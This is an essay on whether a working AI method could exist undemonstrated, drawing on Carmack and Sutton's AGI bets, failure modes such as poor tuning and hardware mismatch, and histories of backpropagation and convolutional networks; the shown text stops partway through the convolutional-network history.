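# Could a workable AI method already exist without anyone having shown that it works?

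## What the hypothesis claims, and what an AI method needs in order to work

The hidden-method hypothesis says that somebody has already worked out how to solve a major problem in artificial intelligence, but the field doesn't know it because the inventor never managed to show the method working. The inventor may have been a poor programmer, or had too little computing power, or had almost no readers. A hidden method is an AI method that would work if someone built and ran it properly, but that no one has convincingly demonstrated. The problem people usually have in mind is how to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can learn and perform any intellectual task a human can. The hypothesis also applies to smaller advances, such as a much cheaper way to train existing kinds of AI system.

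### Three versions of the claim

On the most literal reading of the hypothesis, somebody has already designed a complete method and tried it, but the attempt failed because of a bug, a poorly chosen setting or a computer far too slow for the job. The whole design is in a thesis or an abandoned program, and a competent team with a modern budget could make it work without any new ideas.

A second, weaker version claims that one decisive component exists unnoticed and that everything else the system needs is standard. The physicist David Deutsch has made a claim that sounds similar. A post in the forum thread *One of many roads to AGI* quotes him as finding it plausible that "just a single idea stands between us and the breakthrough", though the idea would have to be extraordinarily good. Deutsch seems to mean an idea that nobody has had yet, whereas a hidden method requires that somebody has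 already had it. This version also assumes that progress comes in identifiable insights, which may be wrong. The essay *35 thoughts about agi and 1 about gpt 5* raises the possibility of a long, slow grind after which people look back for the key insights and cannot find any, in which case there is no decisive component to discover.

In the third version of the hypothesis, all the ingredients are in print but nobody has put them together. A commenter on the forum LessWrong stated it most plainly in a 2012 thread, *AI cooperation is already studied in academia as “program equilibrium”*. The commenter wrote that it would be no surprise if "every insight needed for AGI had already been published somewhere" and people had not noticed the pieces and combined them. As evidence, the commenter cited how slowly ideas spread. Georg Cantor's diagonal argument, which proves that some infinities are larger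 than others, is more than a century old and simple enough for an interested eleven-year-old, yet hardly anyone outside mathematics knows it. This example shows that laypeople miss ideas, which is much weaker evidence for the hypothesis than specialists missing them would be.

The subject of the thread is a better example. The person who started it had just learned that an idea popular on the forum, computer programs that cooperate by reading each other's source code, was already in a 2004 paper by Moshe Tennenholtz. The poster had searched for earlier work, and so had a mathematician at the poster's request, but neither knew the keywords and neither found any. The poster eventually came across the literature while looking for something else.

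This version is perhaps the easiest of the three to believe, but it is the hardest to act on. Suppose a workable method needs six ideas and the literature holds a thousand plausible candidates. There are about 1.4 quadrillion ways to choose six. An expert could quickly reject most of them, but choosing the right six and making them work together takes a good deal of invention, so it is debatable whether the method already existed.

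The hypothesis concerns hidden methods, which nobody has shown to work. The inventor of a hidden method may be convinced of its value but has no result to point to, even if the method is described in a journal that anyone can read. A secret method is different because its owners have built it, measured it and know that it works, while outsiders do not. They may already be running it in a data centre and earning money from it. Companies certainly keep some of their progress secret, but that is a separate reason for outsiders to be surprised.

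### Carmack's bet

John Carmack, the programmer of the games *Doom* and *Quake*, holds a related view. He argued in Dallas Innovates' *Exclusive Q&A* in 2023 that the program for AGI will come to "a few tens of thousands of lines of code", which one person could write. The Chrome browser, for comparison, has 20 to 30 million. Carmack had recently left Meta to work full-time on his AGI company, Keen Technologies, and has put several years of work and $20 million of investors' money behind this view.

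He had two reasons. First, human DNA holds less than a gigabyte of information, and he estimated that only about 40 megabytes of it describes the brain, so the instructions for building an intelligence cannot be very long. Second, AI programs are already short. The core code of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, or of AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is thousands of lines long, though it relies on a large framework of supporting software.

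If that is right, a lone researcher could in principle have written the code years ago, which connects Carmack's argument to the hidden-method hypothesis. But the argument is only about how much code is needed, and the right few thousand lines could still be very hard to find.

Carmack put the chance of clear signs of AGI by 2030 at perhaps 60%, and by 2050 at 95%. He thought about half a dozen insights were still missing, and suspected that some of them might be old. He said work from the 1970s, 1980s and 1990s "didn't pan out, just because they didn't have enough scale". Researchers then had one-megahertz computers instead of today's clusters of graphics chips. He also complained of groupthink. The big laboratories hire from the same pool of academics and can reproduce each other's results within a couple of months, so they all search in the same place, and he wanted to try a random point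 somewhere else.

Carmack's view does not match any one of the three versions. He said the insights "need to happen", so at least some of them are ideas nobody has had, and the old papers, which he did not name, might supply others. He told Dallas Innovates that the bet would probably fail, but that even a chance of a couple of percent would justify it, given what AGI would be worth.

Keen then brought in Richard Sutton, who later shared the 2024 Turing Award for founding modern reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns by trial and error from rewards. The Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute's announcement, *John Carmack & Rich Sutton Partner to Accelerate AGI Development*, quotes Carmack repeating his complaint that the field is "dominated by fashions that may yet hinder important breakthroughs". In a talk that the institute summarised in *Keen Technologies Research Directions*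 (2025), he argued that researchers had grown too comfortable with simulations that pause until the AI acts, and he described a robot that plays a real Atari console.

*Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, 2026), written with Sutton and Carmack, describes that robot in full. A camera films a small screen, a desktop computer chooses a move, and three motors push an ordinary joystick. The platform costs under $1,000. The learning program played six games for five and a half hours each, at least four times over, and improved at all of them in about 145 hours of running without human help. When the team moved the trained programs to a second robot built to the same design, the programs did worse on all six games. In *Pong*, the paddle moved the right way but just missed the ball. The team let the program keep learning on the second robot in two of the games, and it improved again in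 both.

Javed and colleagues wanted to know whether existing learning algorithms could run on such a robot, and found that they could. This is careful work, but it is not one of the half-dozen insights. A month later Sutton and his co-author Khurram Javed left to found a company, Oak Lab.

### What a working method consists of

The Atari player is also useful because Javed and colleagues published every setting, so a reader can examine each part and see how little of the system anyone would call "the idea".

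The method centres on a neural network, which is a long chain of simple arithmetic. The network takes in numbers, here the colours of the pixels in a camera image. It multiplies them by other numbers, called weights, adds up the results, sets any negative totals to zero, and passes the results to the next layer, which does the same with its own weights. A number comes out at the end. The weights determine what the network does, and they start out random, so the output is useless at first. To train the network, the computer runs an example through it, measures how wrong the output was, calculates which way to change each weight to reduce the error, and moves every weight a little that way. It repeats this many thousands of times for a small system and vastly more for a large one such as GPT-3, which had well over 100 billion weights.

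The architecture is the layout of the network, including the number and type of layers and how they are connected. The Atari player shrinks each camera frame to 128 by 128 pixels and passes it through layers that each process small patches of the image. The first layer has 24 pattern detectors, and the number doubles at each layer after that. Partway through, the network adds in a record of the player's recent joystick moves. It outputs a single number, an estimate of future reward.

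Next comes the training objective, the definition of "wrong". For the Atari player the right answer, or target, is

target = r₁ + 0.99·r₂ + 0.99²·r₃ + … + 0.99¹¹·r₁₂ + 0.99¹²·V

where r₁ to r₁₂ are the rewards that arrive over the next 12 frames and V is the network's own estimate of everything after that. Training shrinks the square of the difference between the network's output and this target. Twelve frames last 0.4 seconds, so the program learns from less than half a second of real consequences plus a guess. The guess comes from an older copy of the network, which the program replaces every 32 frames.

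The optimiser is the rule that turns errors into changes to the network's weights. This system uses AdamW for most of the network and a simpler optimiser for the last layer. The basic step size (the learning rate) is about 0.00006 for AdamW and an eighth of that for the simpler one. The data are the robot's own experience, which the program stores in memory. It learns from 16 moments at a time, the four most recent and twelve drawn at random from memory.

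A method also needs compute, the number of arithmetic operations that training or running a system takes, which researchers count in FLOP (floating-point operations). A run here lasts 600,000 steps at 30 a second on one desktop machine. The game runs in real time, so the network has to be small enough to choose a move and learn from the last one before the next frame. Cheap hardware therefore limits the architecture. Researchers in past decades worked under far tighter limits of the same kind.

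The last requirement is tuning, which means choosing all the numbers that training does not set by itself. Javed and colleagues list two dozen of them. A bad value for just one, such as the learning rate, can stop a network from learning anything.

The ideas in this list are mostly old. The references in *Physical Atari* date the patch-by-patch image layers to 1989 and the method of learning from one's own later estimates to 1988, while the optimiser and several of the techniques that stabilise training come from the 2010s. The system also needed many hardware fixes that had nothing to do with the learning algorithm. When screws worked loose, the team glued them, and when plastic gears wore out, the team bought motors with metal ones. Then the joysticks began to fail because the motors moved them too abruptly. The team smoothed the movement, but the new motor settings caused surges of current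 that froze the motors until someone restarted them by hand, so the team wrote code that responds by cutting the power for a thousandth of a second. A group with the same algorithm that gave up when the plastic gears wore out would have had no result to publish.

A system that runs proves little until someone compares it with an alternative. A benchmark is a fixed task with an agreed way of scoring, such as the Atari games, which AI researchers have used for more than a decade. A baseline is an existing method that a new one is compared with. A convincing demonstration is a result that leads informed outsiders to copy a method, which normally requires beating a strong baseline on a task they care about. *Physical Atari* does not attempt this for its learning program, because the team was testing the robot and ran no competing program on it. An inventor with a hidden method has to get all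 the parts right at once and then also beat a strong baseline.

### Where the question stands in late 2026

In 2023 Carmack could say that no AI system had the goals and planning of a cat or a mouse, and that the giant networks of the big laboratories might not lead to AGI. Those networks have since improved greatly. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) records that in September Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same of his company's new model, GPT-6 Astra. Neither defined AGI. With the standard testing software, Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that puts a system in unfamiliar environments without instructions and leaves it to work out the goal. The same model scored 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next.

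A hidden method could still let machines reason and plan with far fewer resources, or fix something the big networks do badly. But it makes little sense now to ask whether a forgotten paper holds the only way to build such machines.

Oak Lab wants both. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Sutton as saying that current deep-learning methods (those built on many-layered neural networks) are "weak and inefficient" and need fundamentally new ideas. According to BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*, the company's long-term goal is an agent with a trillion weights that learns and plans on 20 watts, roughly what a human brain uses, without storing or replaying data. The Atari player did store and replay data. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Javed said that just holding a trillion weights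 in memory would probably take more than 20 watts with present technology, and he looked to hardware from the next five to ten years.

They want to fix language models' lack of continual learning. A language model's developers train it and then freeze its weights, so it can use what a user tells it during a conversation, but the conversation doesn't change the weights. One partial exception is Cursor, a programming tool that updates its code-completion model from the pooled activity of many users. Javed accepts this as continual learning, though of an inefficient sort. Learning from one user, one example at a time, is harder because changing the weights to fit the new example damages what the network learned earlier, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

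Sutton told Sequoia Capital that it is "totally curable", and his cure has two parts. First, the system learns a separate step size for each weight, so that most weights barely change when a new example arrives and old knowledge is preserved. Second, the system keeps adding new units with random weights, because ordinary training introduces randomness only at the start and gradually loses it. Sutton and his colleagues published an algorithm for the second part, continual backprop, in *Nature*. Javed said that many people explored ideas like the first part in narrower settings between about 2016 and 2018, but that nobody has yet made them work in general.

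That puts Sutton somewhere between the second and third versions of the hypothesis, because the main ideas are in print and what remains is to "put those together really well". He has an audience but has not yet shown that the method works. Showing it will be expensive, because Javed does not think anyone can add these algorithms to an existing model, so someone would have to train a new one from scratch.

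## How a working method can fail to look like one

A sound idea can give a poor result because an experiment tests the idea together with the code, the settings, the computer and the choice of task. A good programmer could fix some of these failures, but fixing others would take money, a further invention or a different audience.

### Bugs and badly chosen settings

Mistakes in ordinary software often crash the program, but a mistake in code that trains a neural network may only make the network worse than it should be, because training adjusts the weights to work around the fault. The inventor sees a mediocre score and can't tell whether the idea or the code is to blame. Experienced researchers have this problem too. *[Re] Learning to Learn By Self-Critique* (2019) reports an attempt to rebuild a published method for learning from few examples. The researchers had to guess details that the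 original paper left out. The method still helped, but they could not say whether the paper lacked something crucial or their own code had errors.

Poor tuning can also make a working method look like a failure, even when the code has no bugs. In *Black Magic in Deep Learning*, Anand, Wang and colleagues (2020) gave 31 people the same image-recognition network, the same pictures and two hours to choose up to 15 settings. The network had to sort the pictures into ten classes, so guessing would score about 10%. Random settings averaged 42%, with a very wide spread. The participants' final choices averaged 56%, and people with more months of deep-learning experience tended to do better (the rank correlation was 0.60, where 1 would be a perfect match). Even experts' scores could differ by five percentage points.

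In this small study of one network, every participant who began with the suggested default values ended above 50%. Defaults come from other people's long experience with standard methods, so the inventor of a new method has none to start from.

Poor tuning can easily hide a real but modest advantage. AdamW, the optimiser in the Atari player, is also the usual choice for training language models, and researchers keep proposing replacements. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tuned AdamW and ten rivals with equal care. The best rivals reached the same performance as AdamW up to 1.4 times as fast. Correcting only the learning rate in a widely copied AdamW recipe for a small language model made training up to twice as fast. An inventor who made a tuning mistake of that size with one of the better rivals would have concluded that it was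 slower than AdamW. Copying AdamW's settings can also put a rival at a disadvantage. For example, Lion works best with a weight decay (a setting that steadily shrinks the weights towards zero) of about 0.6, compared with 0.1 for AdamW.

The published papers usually made the opposite mistake. Many claims that a new optimiser doubled training speed came from comparing it with a badly tuned AdamW, so poor tuning also produces false successes. Better engineering alone would fix both problems, given enough runs to find good settings.

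### Missing companion techniques

Some ideas don't show much benefit until they are combined with others. Two reinforcement-learning algorithms are a well-measured example. Changing a program's network too much in one update can ruin behaviour it has already learned. Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), from 2015, limits each change with a computationally demanding calculation. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), from 2017, replaced that calculation with a simple cut-off and scored better, and researchers generally credited the cut-off.

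Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, compared PPO's standard code with the paper that introduced it. The code contained nine additions that the paper barely described or left out. Some look trivial, such as dividing the rewards by a running measure of their spread or lowering the learning rate during training. The team tested all 16 combinations of four of these additions on two simulated walking figures, and PPO needed three of the four to reach its best scores. They then ran PPO without the additions and TRPO with them. The additions affected the score more than the choice of algorithm did, and accounted for most of PPO's lead over TRPO.

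An inventor who had thought of the cut-off and implemented it cleanly, but without any other technique, would have missed most of that gain. Better engineering fixes this when the companion technique already exists and the inventor knows about it. If nobody has invented the companion technique yet, the method can't show its full benefit until someone does.

### Too little compute, or the wrong kind

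A method may need more compute or more examples than its inventor has. Efficient code helps, but making a program ten times faster is not enough if the method needs a thousand times more compute. An inventor who blames a weak result on lack of scale may therefore be right, but cannot assume it, because small tests can also make a method look better than it is. In Wen and colleagues' study, the advantage of the best new optimisers shrank to 1.1 times in the largest models.

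The type of computer matters as well as its power. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Sara Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Graphics chips are very fast at multiplying large grids of numbers, which is most of the computation in an ordinary neural network. An idea that depends on some other operation may run very slowly on them. Hooker's example is the capsule network, a 2017 image-recognition design meant to cope better with rotated objects. Its unusual operations run reasonably well on general-purpose processors but very poorly on the specialised chips that make ordinary networks practical. Programming languages can have a similar effect. Until the mid-1990s, AI researchers favoured Lisp and Prolog, which suit logical rules but are awkward for neural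 networks.

*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that current chips could hold back text diffusion, a method that drafts a whole passage and refines it instead of writing one word after another. Designers optimise these chips for transformers, the architecture behind most of today's language models.

Hardware can even determine which of two closely matched methods performs better in a test. Wen and colleagues trained on 128 of Google's chips and needed batches of at least 400,000 word fragments per update to keep them all in use. With batches that large, the optimiser Muon beat another, Mars. A study by Semenov and colleagues, apparently run on eight or fewer graphics chips, did its most careful tuning with batches of 100,000 fragments or less and found that Mars beat Muon. Wen's team attributed the disagreement largely to batch size.

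A skilled programmer can sometimes make an awkward operation fast by writing special routines. If the method needs a new kind of chip, better programming isn't enough. Hooker put the typical cost of developing one at $30 million to $80 million and the time at two to three years. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends writing algorithms for new hardware before it is widely available, which works only if researchers correctly guess what hardware is coming.

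Hooker concedes that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. This weakens the argument, because supporters of any failed idea can blame the hardware.

### The wrong test and the wrong readers

Sometimes a method works, but its inventor has tested it on the wrong task. For example, Sutton's algorithms for continual learning would look like a waste of computing time on a benchmark that trains a network once, freezes it and then scores it, because the benchmark doesn't measure what the network could have learned afterwards.

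A method's ranking can also depend on when it is measured. Wen and colleagues found that the error curves of two optimisers can cross several times as the learning rate falls, so the one that leads halfway through training may finish behind. The ranking also changed with the amount of training text. Muon did best with smaller amounts, but Kron and Soap overtook it when the team used eight times the standard amount for the model's size. An inventor who has chosen the wrong test needs a different one, because better engineering would raise the method's score without showing what the method is good for.

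Some results go almost unread. Works in Progress' *Waking up science's sleeping beauties* (2023) calls them "undiscovered public knowledge", a phrase from the information scientist Don Swanson. A result may be published somewhere obscure, or the techniques needed to exploit it may belong to a different field, whose members never see it.

Unfamiliar vocabulary makes this worse, as the forum poster of 2012 found when searching for Tennenholtz's work without knowing its keywords. *What's in a name?* traces a biochemistry concept that was first called "fluctuation fit" and later reappeared as "conformational selection". Better engineering helps only indirectly, by producing a program that beats a famous baseline and so attracts readers wherever its description appeared. Without such a program, the paper has to reach somebody who can build one.

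### How many attempts it takes

Tolstoy's *Anna Karenina* opens with the remark that happy families are all alike, while every unhappy family is unhappy in its own way. Hooker thinks most breakthroughs in computing follow the same rule: many things have to go right, and a single deficiency is enough for failure. A simple calculation shows how harsh this rule can be. All its numbers are illustrative. Suppose a method has five details that must each be right, and an attempt gets each one right half the time. Then

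chance that one attempt succeeds = 0.5⁵ = 1/32, or about 3%

chance that at least one of n independent attempts succeeds = 1 − (31/32)ⁿ

Five attempts give about a 15% chance of at least one success, twenty-two give an even chance, and a hundred give about 96%. A method like this therefore stays hidden mainly when few people try it. A harder method can stay hidden even when many people try it. If it has ten such details instead of five, a hundred attempts give only a 9% chance of at least one success.

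The formula assumes that attempts are independent, which is unrealistic because researchers copy from each other. *Clones in Deep Learning Code* (2021) describes how projects that use the same software libraries can end up with duplicated code at every stage, from building the network to evaluating it. The badly tuned AdamW recipe that Wen and colleagues corrected had appeared in at least five earlier papers.

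Suppose everyone copies one of the five details from the same source. Half the time, that detail is wrong and every attempt fails. If it is right, each attempt has a 1 in 16 chance of success. With five attempts, copying lowers the chance of at least one success only from 15% to 14%. With a hundred attempts, it lowers the chance from 96% to 50%, and further attempts cannot raise it above that. Carmack's complaint that the big laboratories all search in the same place makes sense given this arithmetic, because adding more groups helps little if they all share a wrong assumption.

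The coin-toss model also underestimates the chance of success because it leaves out learning from failure. If every corrected detail improves the score a little, a single team can start with any combination, change one detail at a time and keep the changes that help. It will have all five right after at most six runs. In the study by Anand and colleagues, experienced participants reached a given accuracy in fewer tries than novices, who mostly guessed. The methods most likely to stay hidden are therefore those that show no improvement until every detail is right.

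Fashion also affects how many people try an idea. *Large-scale analysis of delayed recognition using sleeping beauty and the prince* describes a bandwagon effect in which citations tend to go to papers near the current front of a field. But experts have a good reason to leave most unproven claims alone.

### Why experts reasonably ignore most claims

The reason comes from Bayes' rule, which tells us how far a piece of evidence should change a probability. The numbers here are again illustrative. Suppose one claim in 10,000 is real. (For comparison, van Raan and Winnink (2019), in *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research*, found that about one in 1,000 little-cited medical papers later became much cited, though that measures attention and not truth.) An expert gives each claim a quick test, which passes 90% of real methods and 1% of false ones. The odds that a claim is real, once it has passed,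 are

odds before the test × (pass rate of real methods ÷ pass rate of false ones) = 1/9,999 × 0.90/0.01 = about 1 to 111

So a claim that passes the test is still less than 1% likely to be real. The test is good, but false claims are so common that even the 1% of them that pass outnumber the real methods.

Now suppose the real methods are badly built, so only 20% of them pass. The table shows what happens to a million claims, of which 100 are real.

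| | Real methods well built | Real methods badly built |
|---|---|---|
| Real methods that pass | 90 | 20 |
| False claims that pass | 9,999 | 9,999 |
| Chance that a claim that passes is real | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Chance that a claim that fails is real | 1 in 99,000 | 1 in 12,400 |

Bad building makes a pass less informative, and it also makes 80 of the 100 real methods fail. People are most likely to misread the bottom row. When a well-built version fails, the claim becomes about ten times less likely to be real. When a badly built version fails, the chance falls only from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 12,400, so an expert who saw that failure should barely change their view. A reader who knows only that somebody tried the idea without success could easily conclude far too much.

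If the methods are well built, passing a second independent test raises the chance that a claim is true from 0.9% to about 45%, and passing a third raises it to about 99%. But more than 10,000 claims from the first round need retesting, and someone has to write new code for each, because rerunning the old code would repeat its mistakes.

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi thought scientists were right to reject work that looked implausible. As Hook (2021) recounts in *Scientific Dissent*, Polanyi argued that cranks and bunglers would otherwise swamp the journals, and that scientists had to accept the risk of suppressing some good work for a time. The leading authorities had dismissed his own theory of how gases stick to solid surfaces, which later proved correct, and he still thought they had been right to do so.

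### Premature discoveries

In 1972 the molecular geneticist Gunther Stent proposed a way to identify claims that look implausible enough to ignore. His paper *Prematurity and Uniqueness in Scientific Discovery* defines a discovery as premature if no series of simple logical steps connects its implications to "canonical, or generally accepted, knowledge". Stent wanted a definition that did not mention neglect, because otherwise calling a discovery premature would not explain why it was neglected.

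Stent's main example was Oswald Avery's evidence, published in 1944, that genes are made of DNA. Chemists then believed that DNA repeated the same four units in a fixed order, so nobody could see how it might carry information. According to Stent, geneticists knew about the result but could do little with it for eight years.

Stent also applied the criterion to unsettled claims. Some psychologists had reported that a tissue extract from a trained animal could transfer its memory to an untrained one. Other laboratories had trouble repeating the results, which may well have been false. But few brain researchers tried to repeat them, although a true result would have been enormously important. Nothing they knew about the brain could explain how a molecule might store such a memory, so they saw no point in checking.

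Prematurity therefore keeps the number of attempts low. It should be less of an obstacle in AI than in genetics, because people will adopt a program that outperforms others even if they don't understand why. Researchers adopted PPO, for example, while attributing its success to the wrong part of the algorithm. But a method can be adopted this way only after someone has shown that it gives good results, which no one has done for a hidden method.

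The geneticist Bentley Glass (1974), in *The Long Neglect of Genetic Discoveries and the Criterion of Prematurity*, objected that Avery's work did not fit the theory, although he accepted that the work of Gregor Mendel and two others did. Glass had been at the 1946 symposium where Avery's group presented its work, and remembered great interest and wide discussion. Other researchers then purified the material further and found the same effect for other traits and in other bacteria. Glass thought eight years was quick progress so soon after the war, and he attributed what delay there was mainly to doubt that a result about one trait of one bacterium applied to genes in general.

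In *Reply to H. V. Wyatt*, Lederberg (1972) also insisted that geneticists knew the work. He had tried to produce the same effect in a mould, failed, and thought the failure wasn't worth reporting. If such failures often go unreported, nobody can count how many people have tried an idea.

Hook, who defends Stent's concept, replies that the answer depends on which scientists one means. Microbiologists quickly repeated Avery's work. Most geneticists studied higher organisms and lacked the biochemistry to judge whether stray protein had contaminated the DNA, so they ignored a claim they could not use. Hook's reply preserves Stent's account for those geneticists but makes it harder to refute, because a defender can nearly always find some group for whom a discovery came too early.

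The two explanations call for different remedies. If doubts about generality are holding a method back, its inventor can answer them by making it work on a second and third task, which takes engineering. If the method is premature in Stent's sense and has no result to show, someone may first have to explain why it should work.

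## Case histories from AI: methods that existed years before they were shown to work

Several methods central to today's AI saw little or no use for years after they were first described. Four have well-recorded histories: backpropagation, which trains nearly every neural network; convolutional networks, which made computers good at recognising images; attention, the core operation of language models; and diffusion models, which generate pictures. The delays ranged from five to twenty-six years, and a better programmer could have shortened some of them far more than others.

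### Backpropagation, 1970 to 1986

Backpropagation calculates, in one sweep, how steeply the error rises or falls as each weight increases. It relies on the chain rule of calculus. For example, if a small change in A causes a change twice as large in B, which in turn causes a change three times as large in C, then C changes six times as much as A.

The smallest two-layer network has one unit in each layer. It multiplies an input x by a weight w₁ and passes the result through a smooth S-shaped curve, which gives a number h between 0 and 1. It then multiplies h by a second weight w₂ to get the output y. If the right answer is d, the error is E = ½(y − d)². Let x = 2, w₁ = 0, w₂ = 2 and d = 0. The curve turns 0 into 0.5, so h = 0.5, y = 1 and E = 0.5. The computer now works backwards from the error:

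slope for y = y − d = 1

slope for w₂ = 1 × h = 0.5

slope for h = 1 × w₂ = 2

slope for w₁ = 2 × 0.25 × x = 1

The 0.25 is the steepness of the curve at that point. Moving each weight against its slope by a tenth of the slope's size gives w₁ = −0.1 and w₂ = 1.95, which reduces the error from 0.5 to about 0.39.

Each line reuses a result from an earlier one, so the computer never repeats a calculation. The alternative, nudging each weight in turn and running the network again, would take 2,579 runs for a single update of 2,578 weights. Griewank (2012) explains in *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?* that the backward sweep takes only a small multiple of the computation for one run, however many weights there are.

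Seppo Linnainmaa, a student at the University of Helsinki, thought of the backward sweep in a Copenhagen park in 1970. He wanted to know how rounding errors build up in a long calculation and had no interest in training networks. He wrote his master's thesis in Finnish and published some of it in English only in 1976. Griewank writes that Linnainmaa never promoted the method as an efficient way to compute slopes, and that it had little impact until Griewank telephoned him in the late 1980s. Griewank also writes that a researcher modelling chemical processes discovered the same technique about five years before Linnainmaa.

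Paul Werbos reached the method independently around 1971, as a doctoral student at Harvard, and wanted to train neural networks with it. The essay *backstory of backpropagation* quotes an interview in which he described the response. His committee doubted that the method would work and told him to prove some theorems. The neural network theorist Stephen Grossberg told him it was either wrong or already known. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, objected that biologists believed a neuron's output was always 0 or 1, and said nobody would believe two non-biologists who contradicted them. When Werbos wrote up a simplified version, the committee accepted that it would work but found it too trivial for a Harvard doctorate.

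A political scientist rescued Werbos by giving him a forecasting problem that ten graduate students had failed to solve. Werbos solved it with backpropagation and got his doctorate in 1974. The method became a command in a statistics package at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), so it worked in public software for years before AI researchers took it up. But the thesis title referred to new tools for the behavioural sciences and mentioned neither networks nor learning. Laveen Kanal, who worked on pattern recognition, borrowed a copy in 1975 and lost track of it among his other papers. A 1978 journal article announced the method, but page limits kept out the appendix that explained it.

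As Minsky's objection suggests, the missing piece was a smooth unit. Neural-network researchers of the 1960s used units whose output jumps abruptly from 0 to 1. The output curve is flat everywhere except at the jump, so its slope is zero, and every slope calculated back through it is zero too. Bernard Widrow, who spent years trying to train two layers at once, later said that his group would have "given our eye teeth" for backpropagation. Nobody knew during those years that it needed smooth units.

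The psychologist David Rumelhart rediscovered backpropagation in 1982 and told Geoffrey Hinton, who argued that it wouldn't work. Hinton said that if all the weights start out equal, the units in a layer all learn the same thing. (Starting with random weights solves this.) He also expected training to get stuck in a local minimum, a mediocre solution that no small change improves. He then tested the method by looking for an obscure effect, didn't find it, and spent more than a year on a rival idea, the Boltzmann machine. When that disappointed him, he asked his research group for a volunteer to program backpropagation, and all ten students refused. He wrote the program himself in a weekend. The middle layer did not show the pattern he expected, and he was ready to conclude that the method was poor when he noticed that the error was zero, which meant the network had learned the task.

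Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, gave outsiders working examples to copy. One of their networks learned to tell whether a row of six on-off values was symmetrical, which a network without a middle layer cannot do. Another learned two family trees from 100 of the 104 facts about how their members were related, and got the other four right. They had no proof that training would avoid poor local minima, but in their experience networks very rarely got stuck in them, and adding a few connections usually fixed the ones that did. The paper appeared sixteen years after Linnainmaa's thesis and twelve years after Werbos's.

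Minsky remarked in 1991 that the computers of 1970 were perhaps too slow for backpropagation. A rough count suggests that he was wrong about the 1986 demonstrations. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per connection for each example, so the symmetry network needed some 9 million operations and the family-tree network some 570 million. Helsinki's computer scientists took their heavy jobs to an IBM 7094 in Copenhagen, which could do about 100,000 operations a second. It would have trained the first network in a couple of minutes and the second in about an hour and a half. The hobbyist dbrll has since run a smaller test on real machines. *ATTN/11* describes this earlier program, which uses backpropagation on an IBM computer from 1965 and another from 1970. It learns exclusive-or (output 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1), which Rumelhart had thought was the key to reviving neural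 networks.

Training a useful network would have been much harder. The handwriting reader that Yann LeCun's team built in 1989 took about 170 billion operations to train, which would have taken nearly three weeks on the IBM 7094. The fastest computer of the mid-1960s, the CDC 6600, might have done it in two days. But finding good settings usually takes more than one run, and such machines cost millions of dollars and had many users.

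So a good engineer who was willing to give up on-off units could have produced the 1986 results in the early 1970s, but few people could have followed up on them. According to Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning* (2022), computing became about 1,000 times cheaper between 1970 and 1985, and by 1985 well-funded laboratories had desktop machines.

In *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise*, the essayist gwern argues that introducing backpropagation in the 1950s would have made little difference, because there would have been so little to train with it. Later supercomputers could have run impressive demonstrations, but only for someone who already knew the right techniques, and finding those techniques took many failed runs on the same expensive machines. This argument fits the handwriting reader well, but it seems too pessimistic about the 1986 networks, for which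 a failed run would have wasted minutes or hours.

### Convolutional networks, 1989 to 2012

A convolutional network learns what a pen stroke looks like once and applies that everywhere in a picture, whereas an ordinary network has to learn it separately for each part. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (Le Cun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) used this idea to read postcodes from real American mail. The network slides a window of five by five pixels across the image. At each of 576 positions it multiplies the 25 pixels by the same 25 weights and adds a constant, and the results form a map of where one small pattern occurs. The first layer makes four such maps. The next layer averages neighbouring values, so that a slightly shifted stroke makes less difference, and the following layers repeat the process to find combinations of these patterns. Because the positions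 share weights, the network has only 2,578 separate weights to learn for its 98,442 connections.

LeCun's team used backpropagation to train a network with the same arrangement of layers that Kunihiko Fukushima had published in 1979. After three days of training on a Sun workstation, the network misread 3.4% of the test digits. All the mistakes were on handwritten digits, so the error rate for those was about 4.6%. A personal computer connected to a camera could read ten to twelve digits a second with the trained network installed on an add-in board.

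Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* recounts that banks were using LeCun's system by the mid-1990s, and that at one point it read more than a tenth of all cheques deposited in the United States. But neural networks did poorly on larger and more complicated pictures, and many researchers moved to other methods. By 2008, a computer science student at Princeton could leave a lecture on neural networks thinking of them as a backwater.

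The network needed more pictures, faster chips and programs that could use those chips. In 2007 Fei-Fei Li, also at Princeton, began to collect the pictures. A mentor told her she had taken the idea "way too far". She and a student calculated that undergraduates would need more than 18 years to label millions of images. The project survived because Amazon had recently launched Mechanical Turk, a service for hiring people online to do small tasks. Two years of that work produced ImageNet, a collection of 14 million labelled images. When Li presented it in 2009, the conference gave her a poster rather than a talk, so she turned part of ImageNet into an annual contest, with 1.4 million images in 1,000 categories.

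The chips, called graphics processing units (GPUs), were designed for video games. Each has hundreds of small processors that work at the same time. In 2006 Nvidia announced CUDA, software that let programmers use its GPUs for other jobs. Investors disliked the expense, and Nvidia's share price had fallen by about 70% by the end of 2008.

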